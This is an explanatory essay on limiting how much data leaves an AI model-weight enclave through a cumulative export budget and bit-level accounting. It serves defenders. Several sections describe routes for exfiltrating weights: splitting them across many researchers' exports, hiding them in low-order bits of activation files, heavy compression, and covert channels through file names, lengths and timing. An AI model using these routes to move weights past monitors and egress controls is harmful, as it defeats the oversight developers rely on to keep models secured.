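# Counting what leaves a model-weight enclave across sessions, projects and researchers

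## Why exports must be counted together

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. Large models have hundreds of billions or more, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Developers therefore guard the weights of their strongest models, but some research needs access to them. People who study how a model computes its answers must read its internal numbers, and people who test whether further training removes a safeguard must change the weights. An enclave, a closed computing environment that holds the weights, is one way to let outsiders do this work. Researchers run their experiments inside it and leave with only the results.

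Anything researchers take out of the enclave is an export. It may be a chart, a table of a few hundred scores, or a file of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text, which can run to many gigabytes. Nearly all exports are far smaller than the weights, and someone looking at just one would usually have no reason to stop it. But research goes on for months and involves many people, so exports add up, and a file that nobody would let out whole can leave in pieces.

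Adding up exports requires a unit, usually the bit, which is the amount of information in a single yes-or-no answer. Eight bits make a byte, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. Suppose an enclave holds a model with one trillion weights of 16 bits each, so the file is 16 trillion bits, or 2,000 GB. Suppose also that 60 outside researchers from 12 institutions work in the enclave.

### One file, a rate or a total

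The simplest control checks each export separately. A reviewer or a program opens the file, compares its size with a limit, looks for anything resembling weights, and then releases or holds it. This stops a crude theft, such as an attempt to export the whole weights file under another name. But the decision does not take into account what the same person, or someone at another university, has already exported.

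An egress cap limits how many gigabytes may cross the boundary per hour or day. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, describes a version enforced in hardware. The operator sets the output rate low enough that copying the weights, for backups for example, remains possible in principle but takes so long that defenders could detect and stop an unauthorised copy. The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft before the copy is complete.

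An export budget limits the sum of everything that leaves over a stated period. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. This limit holds even if nobody detects the theft.

The reason is a matter of counting. A file of *n* bits can take at most 2ⁿ different forms, so it can carry at most *n* bits of information about anything. Someone who collects *k* exports of *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₖ bits holds, in effect, a single file of

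*B* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ

bits, and can learn at most *B* bits from it. (The lengths and timing of the files can carry a little more, which a careful count includes.) *B* stays the same whether the pieces left in one afternoon or over two years, and whoever carried them.

A rate cap implies a total, but that total is often too large to be useful. At 10 GB a day, 7,300 GB can leave in 24 months, enough for the whole 2,000 GB file three and a half times over. Tightening the cap to keep the 24-month total to 25 GB would limit exports to about 34 MB a day. A researcher with a 1 GB file of activations would then wait a month for it, while nobody else could export anything. A 25 GB budget would let the same file out in an afternoon and deduct it from what remains. A loose rate cap works fairly well alongside a budget, because it limits how much can escape between a mistake in the count and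 its discovery.

### How a large file leaves in pieces

Suppose the enclave has no budget and only limits each researcher to one export of at most 1 GB per working day. The 2,000 GB file could then be split into 2,000 permitted exports. A researcher working alone would need 2,000 working days, about eight years, to export it all, and by then the model would probably not be worth having.

Two things greatly shorten this. First, a thief may not need the whole file, because a model usually still works when its weights are stored at lower precision or some of them are dropped. If a 250 GB copy were good enough, the lone researcher would need 250 working days, or one year. Second, several researchers can each carry out a share and combine the shares outside, which divides the time by their number.

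| Who exports, at 1 GB per person per working day | Full file (2,000 GB) | Smaller copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 2,000 working days | 250 working days |
| Five researchers from one institution | 400 working days | 50 working days |
| All 60 researchers | 34 working days | 5 working days |

Everyone in the table follows the rule by sending one file a day, each within the limit. In the last row, those files still add up to a usable copy of the model outside the enclave within a week.

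A lifetime limit for each person is better than a daily one, but it fails in the same way if nobody adds up exports across people. With 5 GB each, no researcher could come near 250 GB alone, but 60 allowances add up to 300 GB. To protect the weights, the limit must apply to everyone's combined exports. How to divide that limit among people and how to handle one party with several accounts are separate problems.

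A reviewer might recognise a careless slice of a weights file, but a thief can also hide data inside a real result, a practice called steganography. The last few binary digits of an activation seldom matter to the analysis, so a thief can overwrite them with stolen data, which looks like noise if it is encrypted first. If 4 bits out of every 16 are available in this way, a 1 GB file of activations can carry 250 MB of stolen weights and still be useful for research. The 250 GB copy then needs 1,000 such files, or about 17 from each of the 60 researchers. Inspecting single files is weak against this. Counting exports together is more reliable because the count includes all the data a file could hold, so no one has to guess what is hidden in it.

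Researchers could also export pieces of the weights without knowing it. An intruder who had tampered with the enclave's software could hide the pieces in the exports of 60 honest people and later collect them from poorly guarded university servers. It would therefore be a mistake to count exports together only for people suspected of colluding.

### Limits on outflow so far

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites three earlier sources for the idea of using the large size of model weights to make them harder to steal: a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, and 2025 work by Anthropic.

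The upload-limit proposal of 2024 concerned a commercial service, in which the servers that hold the weights send text to customers all day. Most secrets worth stealing, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, are small files, and no service could cap its traffic low enough to keep them in. Weights are large enough that a cap might work. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each weight. If customers then drew vastly more tokens out of the model than went into its training, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. So the tokens that a top model handles in use should outnumber its training tokens by at most a factor of ten or a hundred, and there may be far fewer. Most of them are tokens the model reads, which need not leave the data centre. The tokens it writes are therefore probably not much more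 numerous than its weights, though this estimate is very uncertain. Compression can shrink the text further if a weaker model, which need not be secret, runs outside the boundary and predicts what the stronger one will write, so that only the corrections have to cross.

Suppose a model with 100 terabytes of weights writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If the books compress to a tenth of a bit per token, they take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, so an upload limit could let every book out and still prevent the full weights from leaving. At one bit per token, the books take up as much space as the weights, so a limit that let every book out could no longer guarantee this. An early experiment with small open models got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked out of reach without further work.

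The proposal's author later found it somewhat less compelling because developers had turned to smaller models, which are easier to slip out in the same stream of text. However, newer models do much of their work in long chains of reasoning that the customer does not need to receive, which reduces how much has to leave the enclave.

The 2024 scheme limits the total output leaving the data centre, without counting it by person. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* builds on the same contrast between text, which compresses very well, and weights, which generally do not. In the layered design it sketches, the most capable model answers only questions with a strict limit on bits, and a less capable gateway model writes out the full text. A research enclave is in some ways an easier case, since 60 researchers need far less output than millions of customers, but activations are unlikely to compress as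 readily as prose.

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments where the model weights are stored. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these "egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures and describes them as preliminary and rather experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the rates over time until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even if its systems were otherwise badly compromised. Setting the limits helped its detection work sooner, because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

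Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the controls in similar terms, as network restrictions on transfer rates that make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It mentions neither a lifetime total nor a count by person. A rate limit alone is reasonable for that purpose, since an intruder who tries to pull terabytes through a slow connection produces unusual traffic, which security staff can block. But an approved export from a visiting researcher is normal traffic, so such a system has very little to detect when sixty people each send what the rules allow.

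Anthropic designed ASL-3 to hold against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and what it calls basic insiders. It left out state programmes that target the company specifically, a small number of groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. The definition was written with employees in mind, but if it is applied to outside researchers in an enclave, all 60 of them fall into the class that ASL-3 does not cover, however honest or unskilled they may be. The gap seems to remain. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were still insufficient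 against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers.

Recent work at RAND, the American research organisation, covers insiders. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights, from ordinary measures that stop amateurs up to network isolation against the most capable states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turns the middle level into 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, which a company should be able to put in place within six to 12 months. It is unclear from RAND's summary whether any of these controls limits the rate or total of outflow, or counts it by person. Current practice may fall short of even this middle level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at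 or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the top of the scale. It sets out what a developer would have to build to resist an operation with roughly 1,000 experts, years to work and up to a billion dollars. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Interpretability work takes place in those enclaves, along with training and everything else that touches the weights directly. Hardware caps the rate at which data can flow out of each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this cap to hold even when detection fails, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes for its own controls.

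The limit is still a rate, so it protects the weights only for a certain time. The draft asks organisations to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but leaves the thresholds open. At 1 GB a day, the invented model's full file would take five and a half years to leave, and a 250 GB copy would take about eight months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the weights stay valuable and how small a useful copy can be. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where they are not. To keep the outputs small, it suggests processing results inside the enclave first, for instance by exporting aggregates instead of raw data.

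Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. A count of research exports kept at the network boundary would miss any disks carried out, so a budget has to count both network transfers and physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues also recognise the splitting problem, but for sequences of computations on a chip. They warn of "composition attacks", in which operations that are each authorised combine to leak data, and they note that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent them. The same reasoning applies to a sequence of exports by people, but they do not extend it to that case. The closest measure in their draft is "bandwidth accounting", which the control on exfiltration lists as an additional measure without specifying a period, a total or whose use the operator should record. Neither that control nor Anthropic's account of its egress limits describes a cumulative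 ledger of what each researcher has taken out and what all of them have taken out together.

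## Setting the lifetime total

Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for outflow, so the operator of an enclave has to work one out, in five steps:

1. Estimate the smallest useful copy, *S*, which is the smallest file from which an outsider could rebuild a model worth stealing.
2. Choose *H*, the number of months for which the weights will stay worth stealing.
3. Choose a safety factor, *f*, and divide *S* by it.
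4. Subtract *U*, the most that could leave in those months by routes that the ledger does not record.
5. Divide the rest over the months and the people.

The lifetime total is then

*L* = *S* / *f* − *U*

and *N* researchers can each export *L* / (*N* × *H*) a month on average.

For the invented model with one trillion weights, assume that *S* is 250 GB, *f* is 10 and *U* is zero. The lifetime total is then 25 GB, one eightieth of the full 2,000 GB file. Over 24 months, that comes to 1.04 GB a month for all 60 researchers together, or about 17 MB each.

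A researcher who exports charts and tables of scores would find it hard to use up 17 MB a month, but activations are much larger. If the model represents each token with 16,000 numbers of 16 bits at every layer (one stage of its computation), one token at one layer takes up 32 KB. The monthly 17 MB would hold the activations for about 540 tokens at a single layer, or roughly a page of text. One 1 GB file of activations would use up 4% of the group's lifetime export total.

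### How small a useful copy can be

Compression damages a model, and a stolen copy is hardly worth the risk if it performs no better than a model anyone can download for free. The 250 GB figure assumes that the hypothetical model still outperforms the best free model when compressed from 16 bits per weight to 2, but no longer does at anything below 2 bits.

Research on compressing models to cut running costs gives this assumption some support. According to *All for 1-Bit* (2026), methods that aim for 1 bit per weight often need 2 to 4 bits in practice. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two 1-bit methods left models of 1 and 3 billion weights nearly unusable. Its own method, which involves retraining, did better on a model with 7 billion weights, but the compressed model still scored 10 points below the original on average. But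 *BTC-LLM* (2025) claims better results at 0.9 bits than other methods achieve at 2. At 0.9 bits, the invented model would fit into about 113 GB.

These methods are meant to produce a copy that works well immediately, but a thief could spend time and money repairing a damaged one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims that such a thief could manage with a copy 16 to 100 times smaller than the original, or 125 GB to 20 GB for the invented model. The paper's full tests covered only models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the claim holds for a model more than a hundred times larger.

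A developer can reduce this uncertainty by compressing its own model to several sizes, testing each copy, and taking the smallest that still beats what is freely available. It would have to repeat the test periodically. Better compression lowers *S* over time, while better free models raise it, because a stolen copy then has to be better to be worth having.

A thief might also train a small model inside the enclave to imitate the large one, then take out the small one. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, thought this would be very hard to hide in a commercial data centre because it would occupy many processors for a long time. That is less reassuring in a research enclave, where training runs are routine. The operator would need to know what each run produces, and should treat a small imitation as a candidate for the smallest useful copy.

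### The period and the safety factor

The period ends when a theft would no longer matter much, for instance because equally capable models have become free to download. Nobody can know that date in advance, so it is safer to guess late.

*H* does not appear in the first term of the formula, and this is easy to get wrong. An operator who allows 25 GB for 24 months may be tempted to allow another 25 GB if the weights are still valuable when the time is up. But the first 25 GB is still outside, and a thief can add the second to it. As long as the weights stay the same, a longer period spreads the same total more thinly. It can also reduce the total, because the routes that the ledger misses have longer to leak. (Replacing the model may justify a new budget, but the passing of time does not.)

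The safety factor of ten, which is not derived from any theory, mainly covers the possibility that *S* is wrong. With a total of 25 GB, the exports can contain a whole useful copy only if one exists that is 25 GB or smaller, which is 0.2 bits per weight. The factor also allows for counting errors and for the chance that part of a copy is useful to a thief who can train the missing parts.

A factor of ten is not enough if large models can be made 100 times smaller, as Brown and colleagues claim, because a 20 GB copy would fit within the 25 GB total. An operator who believes the claim should start from 20 GB. Applying the full factor of ten to that figure would be excessive, since it already assumes extreme compression. Only 2 GB would be left for the whole period, or 1.4 MB per researcher per month. A factor of two would leave 10 GB, or about 7 MB per researcher per month, and would limit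 exports to half of such a copy. Even that margin may be thin. Brown and colleagues suggest that a copy 160 times smaller may be possible, based on early results from a model with 70 billion weights, which they did not fully test. For the invented model, that copy would be 12.5 GB.

The table keeps the factor at ten and *U* at zero, and shows what happens if the smallest useful copy is 50 GB or the period is five years.

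| Smallest useful copy | Period | Lifetime total | Per month, everyone | Per month, each researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 GB | 24 months | 25 GB | 1.04 GB | 17 MB |
| 250 GB | 60 months | 25 GB | 417 MB | 6.9 MB |
| 50 GB | 24 months | 5 GB | 208 MB | 3.5 MB |
| 50 GB | 60 months | 5 GB | 83 MB | 1.4 MB |

An error in the size of the copy is more serious than an error in the period. If an operator plans for 24 months and the weights stay valuable for 60, the research may have to stop early, but the weights are still safe. If the operator assumes 250 GB and the true figure is 50 GB, the researchers may take out half of a useful copy before anyone finds out.

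### Outflow that the ledger misses

A ledger of research exports covers only one way out of the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists several others. A developer's account may have permission to write files to outside storage, an intruder may get into the backup system, and a compromised server can send a message through small delays in its replies.

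The operator can close such a route or count it. To count it, the operator assumes that a thief uses its full capacity for the whole period, however little traffic it normally carries. Suppose a line out of the enclave reports machine temperatures and can carry 50 bytes a second. In 24 months it could carry 3.2 GB, which leaves 21.8 GB for research. A line that could carry 400 bytes a second would leave nothing for research.

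The operator has to divide by *f* before subtracting the 3.2 GB, because the safety factor should apply to everything that gets out. If the operator subtracted the 3.2 GB from 250 GB first and then divided by ten, researchers could export 24.7 GB. The temperature line could carry out another 3.2 GB, bringing the total to 27.9 GB, which is more than a tenth of a useful copy.

A commercial service running on the same weights can leak far more, because an intruder who controls its servers can hide pieces of the weights in the answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check in which the service records every answer and the random seed used to choose its words. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the requests with the same seeds and flags words that the model should not have produced. Even without tampering, two runs differ slightly because of rounding in the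 hardware, and a thief can hide data only in those differences.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the share of the traffic that a thief could use to less than 0.5%. For a 1 TB model whose servers send out 1,000 GB a day, they calculate that theft would then take more than 200 days, up from about one. That share is an upper limit, and they expect the actual leak to be much smaller. But at the limit, nearly 5 GB could still leak each day, giving a thief 25 GB in less than a week.

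If the operator used that figure as *U* in the formula, the total would be far below zero. The running example avoids this by assuming the enclave holds a model that nobody serves to customers. If the developer does sell access to the same weights, it has to protect that service by other means, and the 25 GB limits only what research adds to the total a thief can collect.

### Theft at three speeds

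Rinberg and colleagues also distinguish thefts by how long they take. A fast theft ends before anyone can respond, as when 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights at once. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so security staff have time to notice and intervene. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

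A lifetime total mainly defends against slow theft, where monitoring is weakest. If monitoring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a thief on any given day, a thief who needs two weeks will almost certainly escape detection, and one who needs two years still has a 48% chance of escaping it. Lowering the rate cap only makes the theft take longer, whereas a lifetime total limits the thief to 25 GB no matter how long they wait.

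Even slow theft is worth stopping, because it could finish before the model is out of date. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing the full 1 TB at 5 GB a day would take 200 days, which is well within the 24 months of the running example. If the thief could shrink the file to an eighth of its size, as when 16-bit weights become 2-bit weights, the theft would take only 25 days at the same rate, making it intermediate rather than slow.

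The total also limits a faster theft if the thief uses the counted exit. A thief in a hurry is more likely to break or bypass that exit. The ledger doesn't help then, but a hardware cap on the rate still works.

### Where no useful total exists

The method depends on the smallest useful copy being much larger than what researchers need to take out. *S* has to be the smallest file that is enough for an outsider *given what the outsider already has*. Sometimes the outsider already has nearly everything, so some secrets are too small for the method to work.

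An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves, and a company may train a private one for a model that anyone can download. A thief then needs only the adapter, which is typically 10 to 200 MB. With a factor of ten, the lifetime total would be 1 to 20 MB. Even the higher figure gives each of 60 researchers only 14 KB a month. An informal estimate from 2026, based on about 20 people working in AI safety, puts the normal outflow of a team that uses AI models and agents at 5 GB a week, or roughly 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, an adapter's worth of data leaves in 20 minutes to seven hours, so no limit on volume can distinguish the theft of an adapter from ordinary work.

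A budget of 25 GB cannot protect short secrets such as encryption keys. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded storage system and then needs only the key. A key is commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the budget has room for more than 700 million of them. The remedy is to store keys where researchers cannot read them. The same applies to passwords and to the developer's training methods, which could fit on a few pages and might help a rival build a similar model.

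The gap can also close because the research needs too much output. Some researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that breaks activations down into separate features that people may be able to interpret. Training one on the activations of a billion tokens from a single layer, at 32 KB each, takes 32 TB of data, 16 times the size of the invented model's weights. No sensible total would allow that much output, so the training has to happen inside the enclave. This fits the advice of Thiergart and colleagues to put systems that need large volumes of data there. But the finished autoencoder may also be too large to leave. With a million features, it would have about 32 billion weights and take up 64 GB, more than twice the lifetime total. Other researchers would then have to come to the enclave to check the work.

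Greenblatt put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful defence at about 60%. His main doubt was how much output would have to leave. An enclave's operator can find this out before opening it by asking every project what it expects to export. If the answers add up to 40 GB and the planned lifetime total is lower, the operator can ask for summaries instead of raw data, accept fewer projects, or raise the total to 40 GB. If it raises the total, it should record that the safety factor has dropped from ten to about six.

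## Pricing each export in bits

A lifetime total of 25 GB is 200 billion bits, and the operator has to decide how many of them each export uses up. The obvious measure is the file's size, but a PDF can be thousands of times larger than the numbers in it, so researchers will ask for only the numbers to be counted. The operator needs to know when it is safe to count less than the full file.

When counting the bits in an export, the operator should assume that the researcher may have chosen it as a code. Suppose a researcher asks to export a single word, "yes" or "no", to record whether the model passed a test. If the researcher is honest, the word reveals almost nothing about the weights. But a dishonest researcher could have agreed with a partner outside that "yes" means the first bit of the weights file is a 1. The operator cannot tell which is the case, so it should count the word as one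 bit, the most that a choice between two words can convey under any agreement.

### The counting bound

The same reasoning covers exports of any size. Let *W* be the secret, which may be all or part of the weights. Suppose everything released, taken together, could have had at most *N* different values, and a thief who has seen none of it has probability *p* of guessing *W* correctly in one try. After seeing the release, the thief's probability of guessing correctly in one try is at most *N* × *p*.

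To prove this, write *Y* for the release and *g*(*y*) for the guess that the thief makes on seeing a particular value *y*. Then, adding over all the possible values,

Pr(correct) = Σ Pr(*Y* = *y* and *W* = *g*(*y*)) ≤ Σ Pr(*W* = *g*(*y*)) ≤ *N* × *p*

The first inequality drops the requirement that the release equals *y*, which can only make the event more likely. The second holds because no fixed guess is right with probability above *p*, and the sum has at most *N* terms. The proof doesn't depend on how the researcher produced the export, so it covers honest work, secret codes and random choices.

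If a secret is 40 bits long and every value is equally likely, a blind guess is right about one time in a trillion. An export with 1,024 possible values can raise that to at most about one in a billion. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the operator counts the export as 10 bits, and in general counts an export with *N* possible values as log₂ *N* bits. A thief can reach this limit by exporting the first 10 bits of the secret, so any lower count would understate the leak for at least one encoding.

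The exports from the invented enclave can multiply the thief's chance of guessing a useful copy by 2 to the power of 200 billion. The smallest useful copy has 2 trillion bits, so if the thief could not predict any of them beforehand, 1.8 trillion would still be left to guess.

### Why charges add up

Two exports with *N*₁ and *N*₂ possible values can form *N*₁ × *N*₂ combinations. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits counted for each export can be added, just as file lengths can, no matter who carried the exports.

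Adaptive requests, which researchers choose based on earlier results, need a little more care because the options for the second export may depend on the first. The possible histories of exports form a tree, with a branch for each option at each step, including exporting nothing. The trunk has a weight of 1, which is divided equally among the branches at each fork. A history whose charges add up to *C* bits then ends with a weight of 2⁻ᶜ. If the operator stops all exports at *B* bits, no history can end with a weight below 2⁻ᴮ. The weights of all the histories add up to 1, so there are at most 2ᴮ histories, and the counting bound applies with *N* = 2ᴮ.

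Suppose the first export is a yes or a no. After a yes, the researcher may choose one of 4 tables, and after a no, one of 16. That makes 20 possible histories, each of which uses 3 bits if it starts with a yes or 5 if it starts with a no. A budget of 5 bits allows for up to 32 histories.

The branches at a fork can have unequal weights. An operator can publish a list that charges fewer bits for expected results and more for surprising ones. The proof still works if the sum of 2^(−charge) over all possible results is at most 1. This condition, called the Kraft inequality, allows an operator to charge for a compressed file at its compressed length.

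Information already outside the enclave must determine the options at each step, a condition that an operator could easily overlook. If a researcher reads the weights and then announces that the next table will have three columns instead of four, the announcement is also a message, and its bits must be counted separately.

### Guessing as a measure of leakage

Computer scientists had a measure of this kind well before anyone proposed enclaves for model weights. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leaks by the chance that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. Smith argued that the usual measure, based on Shannon entropy (a kind of average uncertainty), puts no limit on the threat. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which an output raises the chance of a correct first guess. The counting bound caps min-entropy leakage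 at log₂ *N*.

Smith shows why the choice of measure matters with an example of two systems that leak a random 800-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The second always reveals the first 101 bits. Mutual information, the standard measure based on Shannon entropy, is about 100 bits for the first system and 101 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But a thief has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole secret from the first system, and would still have to guess 699 bits with the second. For model weights, a one-in-eight chance of losing the entire file would be a disaster.

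Min-entropy leakage concerns a thief who wants the whole secret, but a thief might want only one layer of the model, or something computed from it. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore define maximal leakage as the largest increase in the chance of a correct guess, over everything a thief might want that depends on the secret. They show that it has a simple formula:

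maximal leakage = log₂ Σ maxₓ Pr(*y* | *x*)

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of a sum over all possible exports, where each export *y* contributes its probability under the weights *x* that make it most likely. In the example with the 800-bit secret, the first system has a maximal leakage of about 797 bits and the second 101.

Each probability in the sum is at most 1, so the total is at most *N*, which gives the counting bound again. If the export is a fixed computation on the weights with no randomness, each of these probabilities is 1 and the leakage equals the counting bound, log₂ *N*.

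A trusted program can reduce the number of bits an export leaks by adding randomness. If the program flips a yes-or-no answer one time in four, the highest probability of each output is 0.75. These sum to 1.5, so the answer leaks log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. (Differential privacy also adds noise, but measures something different.) Noise that the researcher adds doesn't lower the count, because the researcher could leave it out or replace it with stolen data.

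Issa and colleagues also prove that the measure stays the same if the thief chooses a target only after seeing the output, or if the thief gets several guesses and the baseline is the same number of blind guesses. It also does not increase if the thief only has to come within a certain distance of the right answer, which covers a thief who would settle for a lower-precision copy of the weights.

### File length and compression

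Measuring each export by its file length is the easiest method to run and the hardest to get wrong. The gate, the program that releases files from the enclave, counts the bits in the file and adds a few bits for the length itself, and nobody has to understand the contents. The disadvantage is that fonts, formatting and repeated text also count against honest researchers.

Compression reduces the number of bits counted for each export. The operator fixes a public compression program before the research starts, runs each export through it, and counts the length of the result. This is safe because different files must have different compressed forms, or nobody could unpack them, so at most 2ⁿ files can compress to exactly *n* bits.

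*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* gives an idea of how much text could shrink if a language model predicts each token and the likely ones get short codes. An open model with 7 billion weights reduced a set of real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size, and an adapter trained on the same topic brought this down to 0.09. The ordinary compressor gzip only reached 0.77, but the paper calculates sizes from tokens, which makes gzip look worse than the 0.33 or so it achieves on most text.

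With the right adapter, the ratios ran from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat. Computer code compressed to 0.10 with its own adapter but averaged 0.20 with adapters meant for other topics. A program that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone picked the right one 55% of the time. Its overall ratio was still 0.10, because even a wrong adapter helps with text of this kind.

Shortening text before compressing it reduces its size further. When the model rewrote its answers to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could, the compressed rewrites were 0.039 times the size of the original answers, or 0.034 times when the program kept the best of ten attempts.

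These ratios are averages over text that people and chatbots wrote, and a thief will not write average text. Shannon's source coding theorem, which sets the best possible ratio, also concerns the average length. Tokens that spell out encrypted weights look random, and random data does not compress. If the operator counted every text file at 0.09 of its original size, a count of 25 GB could cover 278 GB of tokens, which is more than the whole 250 GB copy.

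The operator should compress each file and count its compressed length as the amount exported. A file of random tokens then counts as its full size or more, because a compressor that gives short codes to likely text has to give long codes to everything else.

The compressor must not contain anything derived from the secret weights. One with the weights built in could shrink a stolen copy to a few bits, and the ledger would count only those bits. If the operator lets the researcher choose from ten adapters, the choice adds another 3.3 bits. A compressor based on a language model also has to produce identical predictions on both sides of the boundary, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that small rounding differences between machines can prevent this. An ordinary compressor that always gives the same result may be better for a ledger, even if it compresses less.

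### Counting the permitted outputs

Agreeing in advance on what an export may contain saves the most bits. The operator counts the possible outputs and records the base-2 logarithm of that number as the bits exported, however large the finished document is.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes an extreme case in which Haiku, the smaller of two models in Anthropic's Claude family, attempts a problem, asks the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises its answer. The ten replies total 10 bits, which is 0.06% to 0.37% of the size of a full response from Opus. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this corrected 23% to 72% of Haiku's answers on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Opus had the correct solution to refer to, and on the easier tests Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so the replies explain only part of the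 improvement. But they count as 10 bits however useful they are, even if every one of them is part of a code.

A more typical export is a table of results. Suppose a researcher runs 500 tests on the model and wants to export the accuracy on each to four decimals. Each figure lies between 0.0000 and 1.0000, so it has 10,001 possible values and counts as log₂ 10,001, or about 13.29 bits. The 500 figures together come to about 6,644 bits, or 831 bytes. If they are rounded to whole percentages, each has 101 possible values and the table comes to about 3,329 bits.

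| What the operator charges for | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| A PDF of the table, by file length | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| A plain text file with one figure per line, by file length | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| 500 figures to four decimals, by permitted values | 6,644 | 831 |
| 500 whole percentages, by permitted values | 3,329 | 416 |

The PDF counts for about 2,400 times as many bits as the table of four-decimal numbers in it. A researcher with a limit of 17 MB a month could export eight such PDFs or about 20,000 such tables.

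The lower count is valid only if the gate enforces the form. The researcher should submit only the 500 figures. The gate checks that each is a permitted value, discards everything else, and sends the figures out. A program outside the enclave can then turn them into a PDF. If the researcher's own PDF left the enclave and was counted as 831 bytes, it could carry almost 2 MB of hidden data.

The form also has to fix the order of the rows. A free choice of order for 500 rows could carry about 3,767 bits, more than all the whole-number percentages combined. Listing the tests alphabetically, under names the researcher registered before seeing the weights, removes this channel.

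The gate can sometimes reduce the count further by checking that each score is possible. If every test has 200 questions, an accuracy can take only 201 values, however many decimals the researcher writes. If the gate rejects any score that doesn't match a whole number of correct answers, the 500 figures count as about 3,826 bits, with no loss of precision.

Rounding figures limits leakage more reliably than adding noise to them. Issa and colleagues show that if a secret number can take any value on an unlimited scale, its maximal leakage remains infinite even with independent random noise added. Rounding an accuracy to a whole percentage limits its leakage to 6.66 bits.

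A reviewer's estimate is the weakest basis for a price. The reviewer may judge that the table is worth only a few bits because it just shows that one training method is slightly better than another. An honest reader may learn no more than that, but a partner who knows the code can read all 6,644 bits. An estimate can be a reason to hold or question an export, but it should never lower the price. The reviewer can lower the price by asking for fewer digits or rows, which reduces the number of possible tables.

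### Names, lengths, timing and format

A file also conveys information through its name, length, format and time of export. A researcher who can choose a 20-character name from lower-case letters, digits and hyphens can put 104 bits into it. If the gate numbers the files instead, the name adds no bits. A file's length counts as 30 bits if it can be any whole number of bytes up to 1 GB, but only 3 if the file is padded to one of eight standard sizes. The table has a fixed length, so its length adds no bits. A choice among four formats counts as 2 bits, unless the researcher made it before seeing the weights.

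How many bits to count for timing depends on how precisely the researcher can control the release. If the gate sends out at most one file per researcher at noon each day, an observer learns only whether there was a file, which counts as one bit per researcher per day. For 60 researchers over 24 months, that totals 43,800 bits, or about 5.5 KB. If researchers could release their daily file at any second of the day, timing would count as 16.4 bits per researcher per day, or about 90 KB in total for the same group and period.

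Either figure is tiny compared with 25 GB, so the operator can deduct the whole amount at the start without tracking it further. But when an export is very small, its timing can reveal more than its content. A single "yes" or "no" that a researcher can release at any second of the day carries about 17 bits.

A fixed release schedule limits leakage better than random delays. Issa and colleagues analyse both methods for network packets. If their results are applied to an enclave that averages ten exports a day, random delays averaging 2.4 hours could leak about 29 bits a day through timing. One daily release of up to 31 files would leak only 5 bits a day through the number of files, but researchers would wait 12 hours on average.

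### A working ledger in Chrome

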